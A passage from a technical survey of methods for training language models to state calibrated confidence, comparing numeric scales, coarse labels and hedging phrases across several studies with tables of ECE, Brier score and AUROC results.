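Adding two wrong answers per question lowered Instruct-T5's accuracy by eight points and raised its AUROC by 0.028, which seems too small a gain to justify the loss. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trade-off, but it had already been trained on these questions, which Hager and colleagues suggest made its answers harder to change. In their main experiments, they added at most one wrong answer per question.

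Wang and colleagues train the model on the labels of wrong answers but not on the answers themselves. This method may avoid the trade-off, but Hager and colleagues did not try it.

### Two levels

The smallest possible scale has two labels. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used an early one in *R-Tuning*. They had a model answer each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the training example if the answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Every example contained the correct answer from the answer key, so the model never trained on its own mistakes. In a second version, they sampled ten answers to each question and used "I am unsure" for the half of the questions with the most varied answers.

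The evaluation used more than two levels, because Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers by a score that combined the probability the model gave to "sure" with the probability of its answer. They measured the ranking by average precision, which takes the share of correct answers above each point in the list, starting from the highest score, and averages these shares. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, average precision was 68.9% with their method and 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. Their method scored higher in 10 of 12 such comparisons.

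Average precision also rises when a model gives better answers, so these results don't measure confidence alone. They also overstate what a user can learn from the text, because the score can separate two answers that are both marked "I am sure". Zhang and colleagues list the two-level confidence as a limitation of their method and expect a numerical value to be more accurate.

Two labels can still be enough for a single decision, such as whether to check an answer, if the boundary between them is in the right place. Someone who wants to check every answer below 90% confidence gets little help from a boundary at 50%. With more levels, users can choose their own boundary after training.

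#### A marker during reasoning

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a model to signal doubt. One version of Llama-3.1-8B states a decimal confidence after its answer. The other writes a special marker during its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. The researchers trained both versions with reinforcement learning, but gave the marker version supervised fine-tuning first.

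The marker is a two-level label, and the rewards determine the boundary between the levels. A right answer gets 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer gets −2 without it and 0 with it. For an answer with probability η of being right, the expected reward is 7η − 2 without the marker and 3.5η with it, so writing the marker gives the higher expected reward when η is below 0.57. An earlier set of rewards (5, 1, −1 and 0 in the same order) put the boundary at 0.20. The paper does not give these boundaries, but they follow from the rewards if writing the marker doesn't change the answer.

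The table shows the results on 1,100 test questions. For a two-level signal, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the two middle columns.

| Training | Boundary | Wrong answers with the marker | Right answers with the marker | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | – | 39% | 8% | 0.66 |
| Earlier rewards | 0.20 | 61% | 16% | 0.73 |
| Final rewards | 0.57 | 76% | 36% | 0.70 |

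Raising the boundary made the marker more frequent on both wrong and right answers, so it caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Discrimination barely changed. The final version also had a penalty for repeating the marker, so the last two rows differ in more than the boundary.

Guo and colleagues then let each trained model look up information when it signalled doubt. The model that ended with a decimal confidence matched the answer key exactly on 41.6% of questions and searched on 48.1%. The model with the marker matched it on 40.9% and searched on 61.4%. The marker model searched more often for similar accuracy, but the marker has the advantage of showing which step of the reasoning is doubtful before the model has settled on an answer. The comparison is weak evidence about the number of levels, because the two models also differ in their rewards and in when they signal doubt.

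### The levels that trained models use

A model trained to write decimals or percentages may use only a few of them. On a test of 500 questions, the Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained to state a decimal wrote seven different values, and a Qwen2.5-7B model trained in the same way wrote eight. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence, so nothing in it favoured a short list of values. (Gemma 3 4B, which wrote only 5% or 95% after SFT, is a more extreme case.)

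The accuracy of Llama's confidence levels mattered far more than their number. Seven evenly spaced levels would add less than 0.002 to the Brier score, but Llama's levels were unevenly spaced, with none between 0.3 and 0.5, and some were inaccurate. The largest group was 182 questions with a confidence of about 0.6, and when the model answered these repeatedly, it was right only 38% of the time. That gap alone adds about 0.018 to the Brier score over all 500 questions, roughly ten times as much as seven even levels would add.

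Guo and colleagues also used SFT to train Llama on two kinds of label, a continuous number and one of four levels, with the same data and procedure. These were baselines for their method, but they provide a rare direct comparison of a fine and a coarse scale. The table gives results on 500 questions that require several steps of reasoning.

| Training | Exact matches | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
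|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| SFT, continuous number | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| SFT, four levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, decimal | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Four levels did about as well as a continuous number. The difference in exact matches between the two SFT models is well within chance for 500 questions, and the differences in confidence are small and point in opposite directions. The choice of targets may have contributed to this result. They were based on the word overlap between a single answer and the answer key, and many short answers match the key completely or not at all, so a finer scale would add little information.

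Whether confidence was written as an integer or a decimal had a larger effect than the number of levels. When Guo and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with integers instead of decimals, ECE rose from 0.133 to 0.234, and the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. They suggest that decimals better fit the meaning of a probability. The evidence is thin because the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison and gives the decimal model's ECE as 0.036 in one place and 0.133 in another, apparently on the same 500 questions.

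Using more values may help during training even if it does not improve the final scores. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Wang and colleagues, a model that had not first gone through supervised fine-tuning gave on average fewer than 5.3 different confidence values over eight attempts at the same question. It rarely gave low confidence to its wrong answers, so the reward had few examples of justified doubt to reinforce. Adding the fine-tuning stage roughly doubled the number of different values.

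### Round numbers and the scale in the prompt

Models also use few levels when nobody has trained them to state confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. The three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 wrote "95" most often and was right on 85% of those answers.

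The preference for round numbers persisted on unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, which contains few round numbers, every model still chose multiples of five for more than 58% of its answers, and some answers were outside the scale. When the lower end of the usual scale was raised from 0 to 60, the models' answers clustered even more tightly near the top. Dai and Wang think the models prefer round numbers because these numbers are frequent in the pretraining text. They support this with the token probabilities of two models, which show the same preference, but they did not examine the pretraining text.

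#### Metacognitive sensitivity and efficiency

Dai and Wang then varied the number of levels and measured what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, or meta-d′. It is another measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calculation picks a threshold, finds the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence above it, converts both shares to positions on a standard normal curve, and subtracts:

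meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers above) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers above)

If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are above the threshold, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37. It is 0 if the two shares are equal.

Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. In studies of people, d′ measures how well they perform the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. The ratio is harder to interpret here because Dai and Wang also calculate d′ from stated confidence, using a different threshold.

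The table gives averages over seven models. The last column, which is not in the paper, lists the values that exceed 0.9 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1.

| Scale | Sensitivity | Efficiency | Values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 19, 20 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 46 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 91 to 100 |

Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales. For every model, sensitivity was lowest on the 0–5 scale and efficiency was highest on the 0–20 scale. The efficiency advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and up to 0.08 for the other models. On MMLU, this advantage held at three sampling temperatures for the two models tested. GPT-5.2 spread its confidence ratings more widely on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. The entropy of its ratings on MMLU was 2.85 bits compared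 with 1.48, equivalent to using about seven values equally often instead of about three.

Part of the difference between scales may come from where the thresholds fall, because Dai and Wang used fixed thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 on every scale. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 exceeds either threshold, so answers rated 3 and 4 are counted the same even if the model's confidence in them differs. On the 0–100 scale, the values the models gave most often, 90 and 95, lie exactly on the thresholds. AUROC needs no threshold and would have settled this, but the paper reports it only for the 0–100 scale.

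The 0–20 scale also had the lowest ECE for every model, but most of this advantage comes from how the answers were grouped. With groups of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With equal numbers of answers in each group, the figures were 0.051 and 0.048. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the same change in grouping reduced the difference between the scales from 0.033 to 0.003.

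#### What prompting implies for training

Dai and Wang did not train any models, so their results describe a model's tendencies before fine-tuning. Those tendencies matter for training because SFT has to make "70" or "35" probable in a model that would otherwise write "95". The results also show that the scale itself influences the confidence a prompted model reports.

But fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the labels and can remove the preference for round numbers. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, learned to write 81 different values. The best scale for prompting may therefore not be the best for training labels. Li and colleagues found percentages slightly better than a 0–9 scale after training with ConfTuner, whereas Dai and Wang found 0–10 and 0–100 almost equal in efficiency when prompting. A direct test of the 0–20 result would require training the same model on both scales with the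 same targets. Wang and colleagues come close to this by comparing four formats, including steps of 0.01 and 0.05.

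## Hedges written into the answer

A hedge such as "probably" has no fixed numerical value, unlike a label such as "70%". People can also disagree about whether "probably" is stronger than "likely", whereas "low", "medium" and "high" have a clear order. Because a hedge is part of the sentence that gives the answer, a model that learns to hedge has to learn a new way of phrasing its answers.

### From a probability to a phrase and back

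Training a model to hedge requires a map from probabilities to phrases. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) uses a map with 16 phrases in eight probability ranges. The map is based on a survey in which 123 people, mostly undergraduates, gave the probabilities they associated with such phrases.

| Target probability | Phrases | Value used in scoring |
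|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | certain | 1.00 |
| 0.87–0.99 | almost certain, highly likely | 0.93 |
| 0.75–0.86 | very good chance, likely | 0.805 |
| 0.63–0.74 | I believe, probably, probable | 0.685 |
| 0.40–0.62 | chances are about even | 0.51 |
| 0.18–0.39 | I doubt, unlikely | 0.285 |
| 0.02–0.17 | little chance, chances are slight, improbable, highly unlikely | 0.095 |
| 0.00–0.01 | impossible | 0.005 |

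For the question about Henry I, a target of 0.7 gives "It is probably Yorkshire". To score the trained model, Chaudhry and colleagues convert each phrase to the midpoint of its range, so "probably" counts as 0.685. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rounding adds about 0.003 to the Brier score, about as much as rounding to five equal levels would. The error is this large because the ranges in the middle are wide.

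The choice of map matters far more than the rounding. Tao, Yeh and colleagues asked people to rate how confident sentences sound in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). Their instructions gave a sentence with "I believe" as an example of a 60 out of 100. The table below gives a calculation for two imaginary models that write "I believe" with every answer.

| Answers that are right | ECE if "I believe" means 0.685 | ECE if "I believe" means 0.60 |
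|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.085 | 0.00 |

The first model's ECE rises from 0.015 to 0.10 even though its output has not changed. The choice of map also determines which of the two models looks better calibrated.

AUROC uses only the order of the labels, but that order can also differ between maps. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) prompts models with a list of twelve phrases that GPT-4o generated. The list runs from "Impossible" to "Definitely" and puts "Probably" after "Likely", while the map in the first table puts "likely" a full range above "probably".

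### Training on a fixed list of phrases

Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, Small and Medium, each in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned one. (The work dates from 2024, and Chaudhry and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the ICLR conference in 2025.)

They take the target probability from the model's own judgement of its answer. The model answers each question four times at a temperature of 1. It then sees the question with one of these answers and some worked examples, and has to say whether the answer is true or false. The target is

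confidence = p("true") / (p("true") + p("false"))

Like Hager and colleagues' method, this gives "Yorkshire" and "Kent" separate targets, but it doesn't need 100 samples per question. Isotonic regression, fitted on a separate set of questions, then converts the score into an observed accuracy.

Before this correction, the self-judgements were fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA, with better calibration for the larger models and the pre-trained ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they were poorly calibrated even after the correction, so Chaudhry and colleagues left that dataset out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned a misconception will presumably also judge it to be true, and a correction fitted to 100 questions can do little to change that judgement.

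The training data came from TriviaQA and the unambiguous questions in AmbigQA, with between 4,000 and 12,600 examples per model. A cap on the number of examples in each confidence range kept the most common phrases from dominating the data. This matters because greedy decoding after cross-entropy training favours the most common label.

The fine-tuned models produced well-calibrated phrases on held-out questions from both datasets, at both sizes and in both the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions. But the test used the same mapping between phrases and probabilities as the training, so it measures whether the model learned that mapping. Lin and colleagues showed that a model can do this even with arbitrary names. Whether a reader would take "probably" to mean 0.685 depends on how well the survey represents that reader.

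Chaudhry and colleagues don't compare accuracy before and after training. They trained the model on its own answers, right and wrong, which should leave its answers roughly unchanged. But the cap on examples per confidence range removes examples mainly from the fullest ranges. If those are the high-confidence ranges, the model trains on a larger share of doubtful answers than it would normally give. Keeping only the correct answers made no significant difference to performance.

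When several phrases express the same confidence range, greedy decoding can choose a less probable range, a problem percentages don't have. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the confidence range from 0.63 to 0.74, split equally between "I believe", "probably" and "probable", and 0.30 to "chances are about even". Each of the three synonyms then has a probability of only 0.15, so greedy decoding would write "chances are about even" if every phrase were a single token. Adding up the probabilities within each range before choosing would avoid this, as would using one phrase per range.

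#### Where the phrase goes

Chaudhry and colleagues compared putting the hedging phrase before the answer, putting it after the answer, and prompting a language model to blend it into a sentence. Calibration error was lowest with the phrase after the answer on both TriviaQA and AmbigQA. Li and colleagues found the same when confidence was expressed as a number instead of a phrase.

Their explanation is that a phrase after the answer cannot influence which answer the model gives. This can't be the whole story, because the probability of any pair of answer and phrase is the same in either order:

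p(answer) × p(phrase | answer) = p(phrase) × p(answer | phrase)

A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly, and sampled from them, would produce the same pairs of answer and phrase at the same rates whether the phrase came before or after the answer. Placement can matter only if learning is imperfect or decoding is not plain sampling. Writing the phrase first is probably harder to learn, because after "There is little chance that it is" the model has to find an answer that is unlikely to be right, whereas after "Yorkshire" it only has to judge the answer it has already written.

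This is awkward for hedges, because in English they usually come before the claim. Chaudhry and colleagues used a model to blend phrase and answer, and the hedge comes first in all six examples they gave it, such as "There is a very good chance that it is sulphur". The best-calibrated form ("Yorkshire. Probably.") is closer to a coarse word label than to ordinary prose. A model could still hedge naturally after each claim, as in "Yorkshire, I believe", but nobody in these studies tested that wording separately.

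### Hedges in free wording

Models and people use far more than 16 phrases, so Tao and colleagues built a set of varied sentences with human ratings. They trained a small model to predict the ratings, then used it to score a language model they had fine-tuned to hedge.

#### The ratings

Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote answers to 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. For each question, each model worded the correct answer in ten ways at each of five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. Tao and colleagues drew 10,000 of the 40,000 resulting sentences and collected five ratings of each from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

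The researchers then kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Their reference group was the workers who had consistently given refusals a 0, as instructed. For each of the five levels, a rating counted as valid only if it was within one standard deviation of that group's mean. The final test set has the 1,622 sentences with at least three valid ratings, of which 988 are at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level.

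If the ratings had followed a normal distribution with the same spread as the reference group's, about 68% would have passed the filter, but only 26% did. Some of the removed ratings surely came from careless workers, since a few had scored refusals at 100. Others may have come from careful people who read the hedges differently. The remaining ratings therefore make people seem to agree more than they do. Even so, an unhedged statement that a first meeting "happened in South Carolina" received ratings from 70 to 85.

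#### The mapper

The mapper is DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, with an added layer that outputs one number per sentence. Tao and colleagues trained one version on the intended levels of the generated sentences (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and another on human ratings of sentences outside the test set. The table shows the error against the average human rating. The last column is the square root of the previous column, which puts the error back on the scale from 0 to 100.

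| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 51 | 7 |
| Mapper trained on intended levels | 85 | 9 |
| GPT-5, asked for a score | 183 | 14 |
| GPT-5, with an earlier prompt for rating decisiveness | 278 | 17 |

An error of 14 points is large when the result is used to compute ECE. Many studies of hedging use a prompted language model for this scoring, so some of the miscalibration they report could come from scoring errors. The mapper's advantage is probably smaller in practice, because it was tested on sentences on which the remaining raters agreed.

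#### Fine-tuning

Tao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being asked. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, grouped them by meaning, and converted the disagreement among them (semantic uncertainty) into one of the five levels. For each question they took 40 sentences at that level from their collection, giving 8,000 training examples. The sentences contained the correct answer, so the examples for a question the model could not answer paired the correct answer with a doubtful hedge, much as in R-Tuning.

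The table shows results on other SimpleQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of easier questions that people typed into Google. ECE leaves out refusals, while AUROC counts them as answers with a confidence of 0.

| Method | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100, prompted | 0.807 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.569 |
| Hedges, no instruction | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
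| Hedges, prompted | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Hedges, fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |
| Semantic uncertainty | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.388 | 0.725 |

On NQ-Open, the model's hedges did not indicate which answers were correct before training. After training, they ranked answers by likely correctness as well as semantic uncertainty did, while requiring one generated answer instead of ten. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, training helped less than instructing the model to hedge. The model still sounded confident there about answers that were nearly always wrong, resulting in an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.755.

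The comparison with numeric confidence is weak evidence about whether hedges or numbers are the better format, because the hedges were fine-tuned and the numbers came from a prompt alone. The hedges did better on NQ-Open, but the numbers had the better AUROC on SimpleQA. The training data also contained refusals for the most uncertain questions, and a model that learns to refuse hard questions can improve its ECE and AUROC without hedging its other answers any better. The comparison doesn't include the accuracy or refusal rates needed to separate the two effects.

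### A phrase as a distribution

Tao and colleagues list the use of an average rating as a limitation, because "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70% confidence. Two studies address this by giving each phrase a distribution of probabilities instead of a single one. Both correct the answering model's output afterwards rather than fine-tuning the model.

#### Swapping one phrase for another

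Wang, Lam and colleagues describe each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as α + β grows. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), a broad hump around 0.5. They fit the curves to survey data or ask GPT-4o for the two numbers.

ECE then needs a new definition, because an answer marked "maybe" no longer belongs to one group. Each answer counts towards every confidence value s, in proportion to the chance that its phrase means s:

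ECE = ∫ |r(s) − s| × f(s) ds

Here f(s) is how often the value s occurs across all answers, and r(s) is the weighted share of correct answers at s.

Under this definition, vagueness counts as miscalibration. A model that writes "maybe" with every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of 0 if "maybe" is fixed at 0.5. If "maybe" instead follows Beta(2, 2), r(s) is 0.5 everywhere, and ECE is the average distance between s and 0.5, which is 0.19. The much narrower curve Beta(20, 20) would give 0.06. These figures make sense if the curve describes a population of readers, because a reader who takes "maybe" to mean 80% is wrong by 30 percentage points.

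On SciQ, a set of science questions, the models that Wang, Lam and colleagues prompted had a lower ECE with phrases and curves generated by GPT-4o than with those from the human survey. ECE was 0.11 instead of 0.20 for GPT-4o, 0.09 instead of 0.19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.13 instead of 0.22 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is only weak evidence that the models use phrases in a sense closer to GPT-4o's than to people's, because the two lists contain different phrases and the human curves may be broader.

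The correction method calculates how much expected calibration error (ECE) would change if one phrase replaced another, and searches for the set of replacements that lowers ECE most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. This gives a rule such as "replace 30% of the uses of 'likely' with 'maybe'". The rule was fitted on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The test treated each phrase as a single probability, the mean of its curve.

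| Model | SciQ, before | SciQ, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

ECE fell sharply where it had been high, and accuracy stayed the same because the answers did not change. Standard corrections that output numbers did about as well, so this rule's advantage is that it still outputs a phrase. But the rule uses only the original phrase, so it treats a right and a wrong answer the same way if both were "likely". Fine-tuning can, at least in principle, distinguish them because it uses the question and the answer.

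The same method works on people. Wang, Lam and colleagues compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients and found that radiologists were generally underconfident with phrases like "possibly" and overconfident with "likely". Under the rule, radiologists reporting on edema (fluid in the lungs) should replace some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". The researchers warn that turning every "present" into "maybe" would make the reports much less informative.

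#### Rewriting the sentence

A fixed list of replacements cannot handle a sentence with several hedges, such as "I'm not really sure, but I think it may be Yorkshire". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the whole sentence instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate a Beta distribution for the answer from its wording, its token probabilities, or the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
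2. Correct the mean μ with a curve fitted to past answers, μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b), where logit(μ) = ln(μ/(1 − μ)), σ is its inverse, and w and b are fitted constants. The concentration α + β stays the same.
3. Find the five hedges whose distributions are closest to the corrected one in a lexicon.
4. Ask a language model to rewrite the answer with those hedges as a guide.

For the lexicon, a model inserted each hedge into 20 simple statements such as "The movie is good". Three small language models then rated each sentence three times for how confident it sounds, with human ratings from Tao and colleagues in the prompt as a reference. Each hedge's entry is a Beta distribution fitted to its ratings (up to 180).

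The test covered five models and three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (a reading-comprehension test) and TruthfulQA. Rewriting reduced the distributional ECE by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA when it started from agreement among samples, and by 38%, 43% and 40% when it started from the original wording. A model given only the two numbers of the target distribution, without the lexicon, matched the intended confidence less closely.

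The same three models rated both the hedges for the lexicon and the rewritten answers, so these results are partly circular. They show that the hedges convey the intended confidence to those models. The evidence that this extends to human readers is a rank correlation of 0.85 between the models' ratings and the filtered human ratings of Tao and colleagues, but the models' scores could still be consistently too high or too low.

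Yeh and colleagues also propose a second measure, Faithfulness Divergence, for how much the truth about an answer would surprise its readers. It treats the Beta distribution as the readers' belief, updates it with the outcome, and multiplies the size of the change by the concentration:

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A wrong answer gets a higher FD the more readers agree that it sounded confident, so a vague hedge reduces the penalty for a mistake. In the "maybe" example, by contrast, the vaguer phrase gets a worse distributional ECE.

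FD also favours underconfidence. When readers agree closely on a confidence c, FD approaches c/(2(1 − c)) for a wrong answer and (1 − c)/(2c) for a right one. If 90% of answers are right, the average FD is 0.50 at the calibrated confidence of 0.90 but falls to its minimum of 0.30 at a confidence of 0.75. Yeh and colleagues describe FD as a diagnostic and advise against using it as a training objective.

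### Long answers and their readers

A paragraph may contain ten claims with different chances of being right. Hedges can qualify each claim separately, which a single percentage at the end cannot do. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with such hedges, using a definition of calibration that does not require assigning a probability to any phrase.

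Under their definition, a reader sees the model's paragraph and then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. For example, diagnoses that a doctor considers 60% likely after reading the model's notes should be right 60% of the time.

In the first of two training stages, Llama writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model condenses them into one, stating each claim with a confidence based on how often it appears in the originals. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary should express high confidence in Alt-J and mention Blur as a remote possibility. Supervised fine-tuning on these summaries teaches Llama to write such a summary in a single attempt. The confidence labels include both numbers and words, such as "I estimate a 30%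 chance of" and "I am certain that".

The second stage is reinforcement learning, with two smaller models simulating the reader. One extracts possible answers to a question from the paragraph, and the other assigns a probability to each. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. As with the Brier score, the average reward is highest when the probabilities match how often each answer is right. For example, if there are two possible answers and the more likely one is right 70% of the time, the average reward is −0.61 when the paragraph leads the reader to give that answer 70%, and −0.93 when it leads the reader to give it 95%.

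Band and colleagues compared their calibrated model with versions of Llama they had trained for factual accuracy on the same questions, without statements of confidence. Human and simulated readers, told to ignore what they already knew, read the models' paragraphs and then answered TriviaQA questions. The readers' ECE was much lower with the calibrated model, and their accuracy was as good or better. With simulated readers, this also held on science, biomedical and Jeopardy questions. SFT alone improved calibration over the factuality-trained models, and reinforcement learning further improved both calibration and accuracy.

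They also tested the models on biographies of 500 people, a task the models had not been trained on. This test scored each claim separately, so each confidence phrase again needed a numerical value. A language model assigned these values using a list from a 1990 study of human readers. Both stages of the calibrated model had lower ECE and higher accuracy than the other models. Part of the gain in accuracy came from less precise claims. In one example, the calibrated model called it "certain" that a Formula 1 designer had a "profound impact" on the sport, a claim that is hard to get wrong and tells the reader little.

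Under the reader-based definition, calibration depends on which reader is chosen, since a text that is calibrated for one person may mislead another. Simulated and human readers agreed closely in these experiments, but many of the statements contained explicit percentages, which a reader only has to copy. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence about text that expresses confidence only in words.

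### What readers make of a hedge

Hedges have other advantages over numbers besides attaching to single claims. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that phrases are more intuitive than percentages, fit into a sentence, work when a device reads the answer aloud, and can show where the doubt comes from. "I don't remember the date" and "historians disagree about the date" might both correspond to 50%, but they call for different responses. None of the trained models learned this distinction, because their targets contained only a probability. Tao and colleagues add that people rarely ask for a confidence score, so a model that hedges by default would convey uncertainty to users who never see a number.

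The main objection is that readers disagree about what a hedge means, and the Brier score gives a way to measure the cost. Suppose different readers take a phrase to mean different probabilities, with mean m and variance v, and the answers with that phrase are right with probability η. The average penalty across readers is

(m − η)² + v + η(1 − η)

Training can remove the first term by changing when the model uses the phrase, but it cannot remove v. If Beta(2, 2) describes how readers interpret "maybe", v is 0.05, more than five times the error from rounding to three levels. If half the readers interpret "I believe" as 30% and half as 70%, v is 0.04. On these figures, disagreement between readers matters more than the number of phrases on the list. A percentage avoids this error only if readers take it at face value, and Wang, Lam and colleagues note that people also handle precise probabilities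 poorly.

People who share a vocabulary would vary less in the probabilities they attach to hedges. A map from hedges to probabilities that suits one group may not suit another, so Wang, Lam and colleagues used a survey of 142 radiologists for the medical reports and the mostly student survey for the language models. A model fine-tuned on the students' map would use "likely" and "probably" as the students do, even when its reader is a doctor.

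## Experiments that change only the format

Researchers can isolate the effect of format by training the same model several times on the same answers and target probabilities, changing only the text that expresses each target. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2022, and Wang and colleagues did it with Qwen3-8B in September 2026. A third such experiment appears in the appendix of a paper on document retrieval. Coarse labels did better than fine ones in some of these comparisons and worse in others.

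### Percentages and names on GPT-3

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They built about 10,000 examples, each with a question, the answer GPT-3 had already given and a confidence label, which was either a whole percentage or one of five words. The label format could not change the accuracy because the answers stayed fixed. Training stopped after about 2,700 examples, when the squared error on individual training questions no longer fell.

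They trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then tested it separately on multiplication and division and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. They then repeated the experiment with multiplication and division as the training set. The "constant" column is for a model that always states the single confidence that would have scored best on the training questions.

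| Trained on | Tested on | Brier, percentages | Brier, five words | Brier, constant | Calibration error, percentages | Calibration error, five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction | Several correct answers | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.341 | 0.164 | 0.240 |
| Addition, subtraction | Multiplication, division | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.153 | 0.190 | 0.106 |
| Multiplication, division | Several correct answers | 0.363 | 0.305 | 0.401 | 0.407 | 0.302 |
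| Multiplication, division | Addition, subtraction | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.099 | 0.068 |

Percentages did much better than the five-level labels in the first comparison and worse in the other three. Precision explains little of this, because rounding to five levels should add only about 0.003 to the Brier score, and the less precise format did better in three of the four comparisons. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two formats perform similarly, and the formats' errors are highly correlated across types of question. But Lin and colleagues report no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of each gap is due to chance.

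Switching the training set shows one way a coarse scale can help by accident. GPT-3 was so poor at multiplication and division that the training set had few targets above 50%, but most of the questions with several correct answers warrant confidence above that level. The trained model was therefore underconfident on those questions in both formats. For a type of question that GPT-3 always gets wrong, the percentage label is "0%", while the lowest of the five words counts as 10%, the midpoint of its interval. If the model wrongly gives the lowest label to an answer with a 65% chance of being right, the average Brier penalty is 0.65 at 0% and 0.53 at 10%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same effect should have helped the words after training on addition and subtraction, where percentages did better.

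#### What the names show

These experiments used the five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "tom", which had done very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest". The model could learn a probability for "tom" from the training examples just as well as for "highest", so the ordinary meaning of the words contributed little or nothing.

This result may not hold for longer lists of labels or smaller training sets. The 2,700 examples average 540 for each of the five labels. A model with only a few examples of each label might well benefit from having already learned that "high" is above "medium". Because the label names are arbitrary, the experiment compares percentages with five codes rather than with ordinary language.

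GPT-3 seems to have learned percentages in much the same way, since it apparently stated only those it had seen in training. If it had treated percentages as points on a scale, it could have written "96%" after seeing "95%" and "97%". GPT-4.1-mini likewise wrote only 12 different values when Steyvers and colleagues trained it without added noise.

If a model has to learn each percentage separately, a finer scale needs more data. An even spread of 2,700 examples over 101 percentages would give each one about 27. The actual spread was uneven. GPT-3 failed nearly every question in many of the addition and subtraction sub-tasks, so percentages near zero were common in training and high ones had fewer examples.

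### Four formats on Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues compared four formats in their work on CalibSFT, a stage of SFT that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Their results for each format come from models that had been through both CalibSFT and reinforcement learning, so they reflect the effects of both stages.

#### Why confidence has to spread out first

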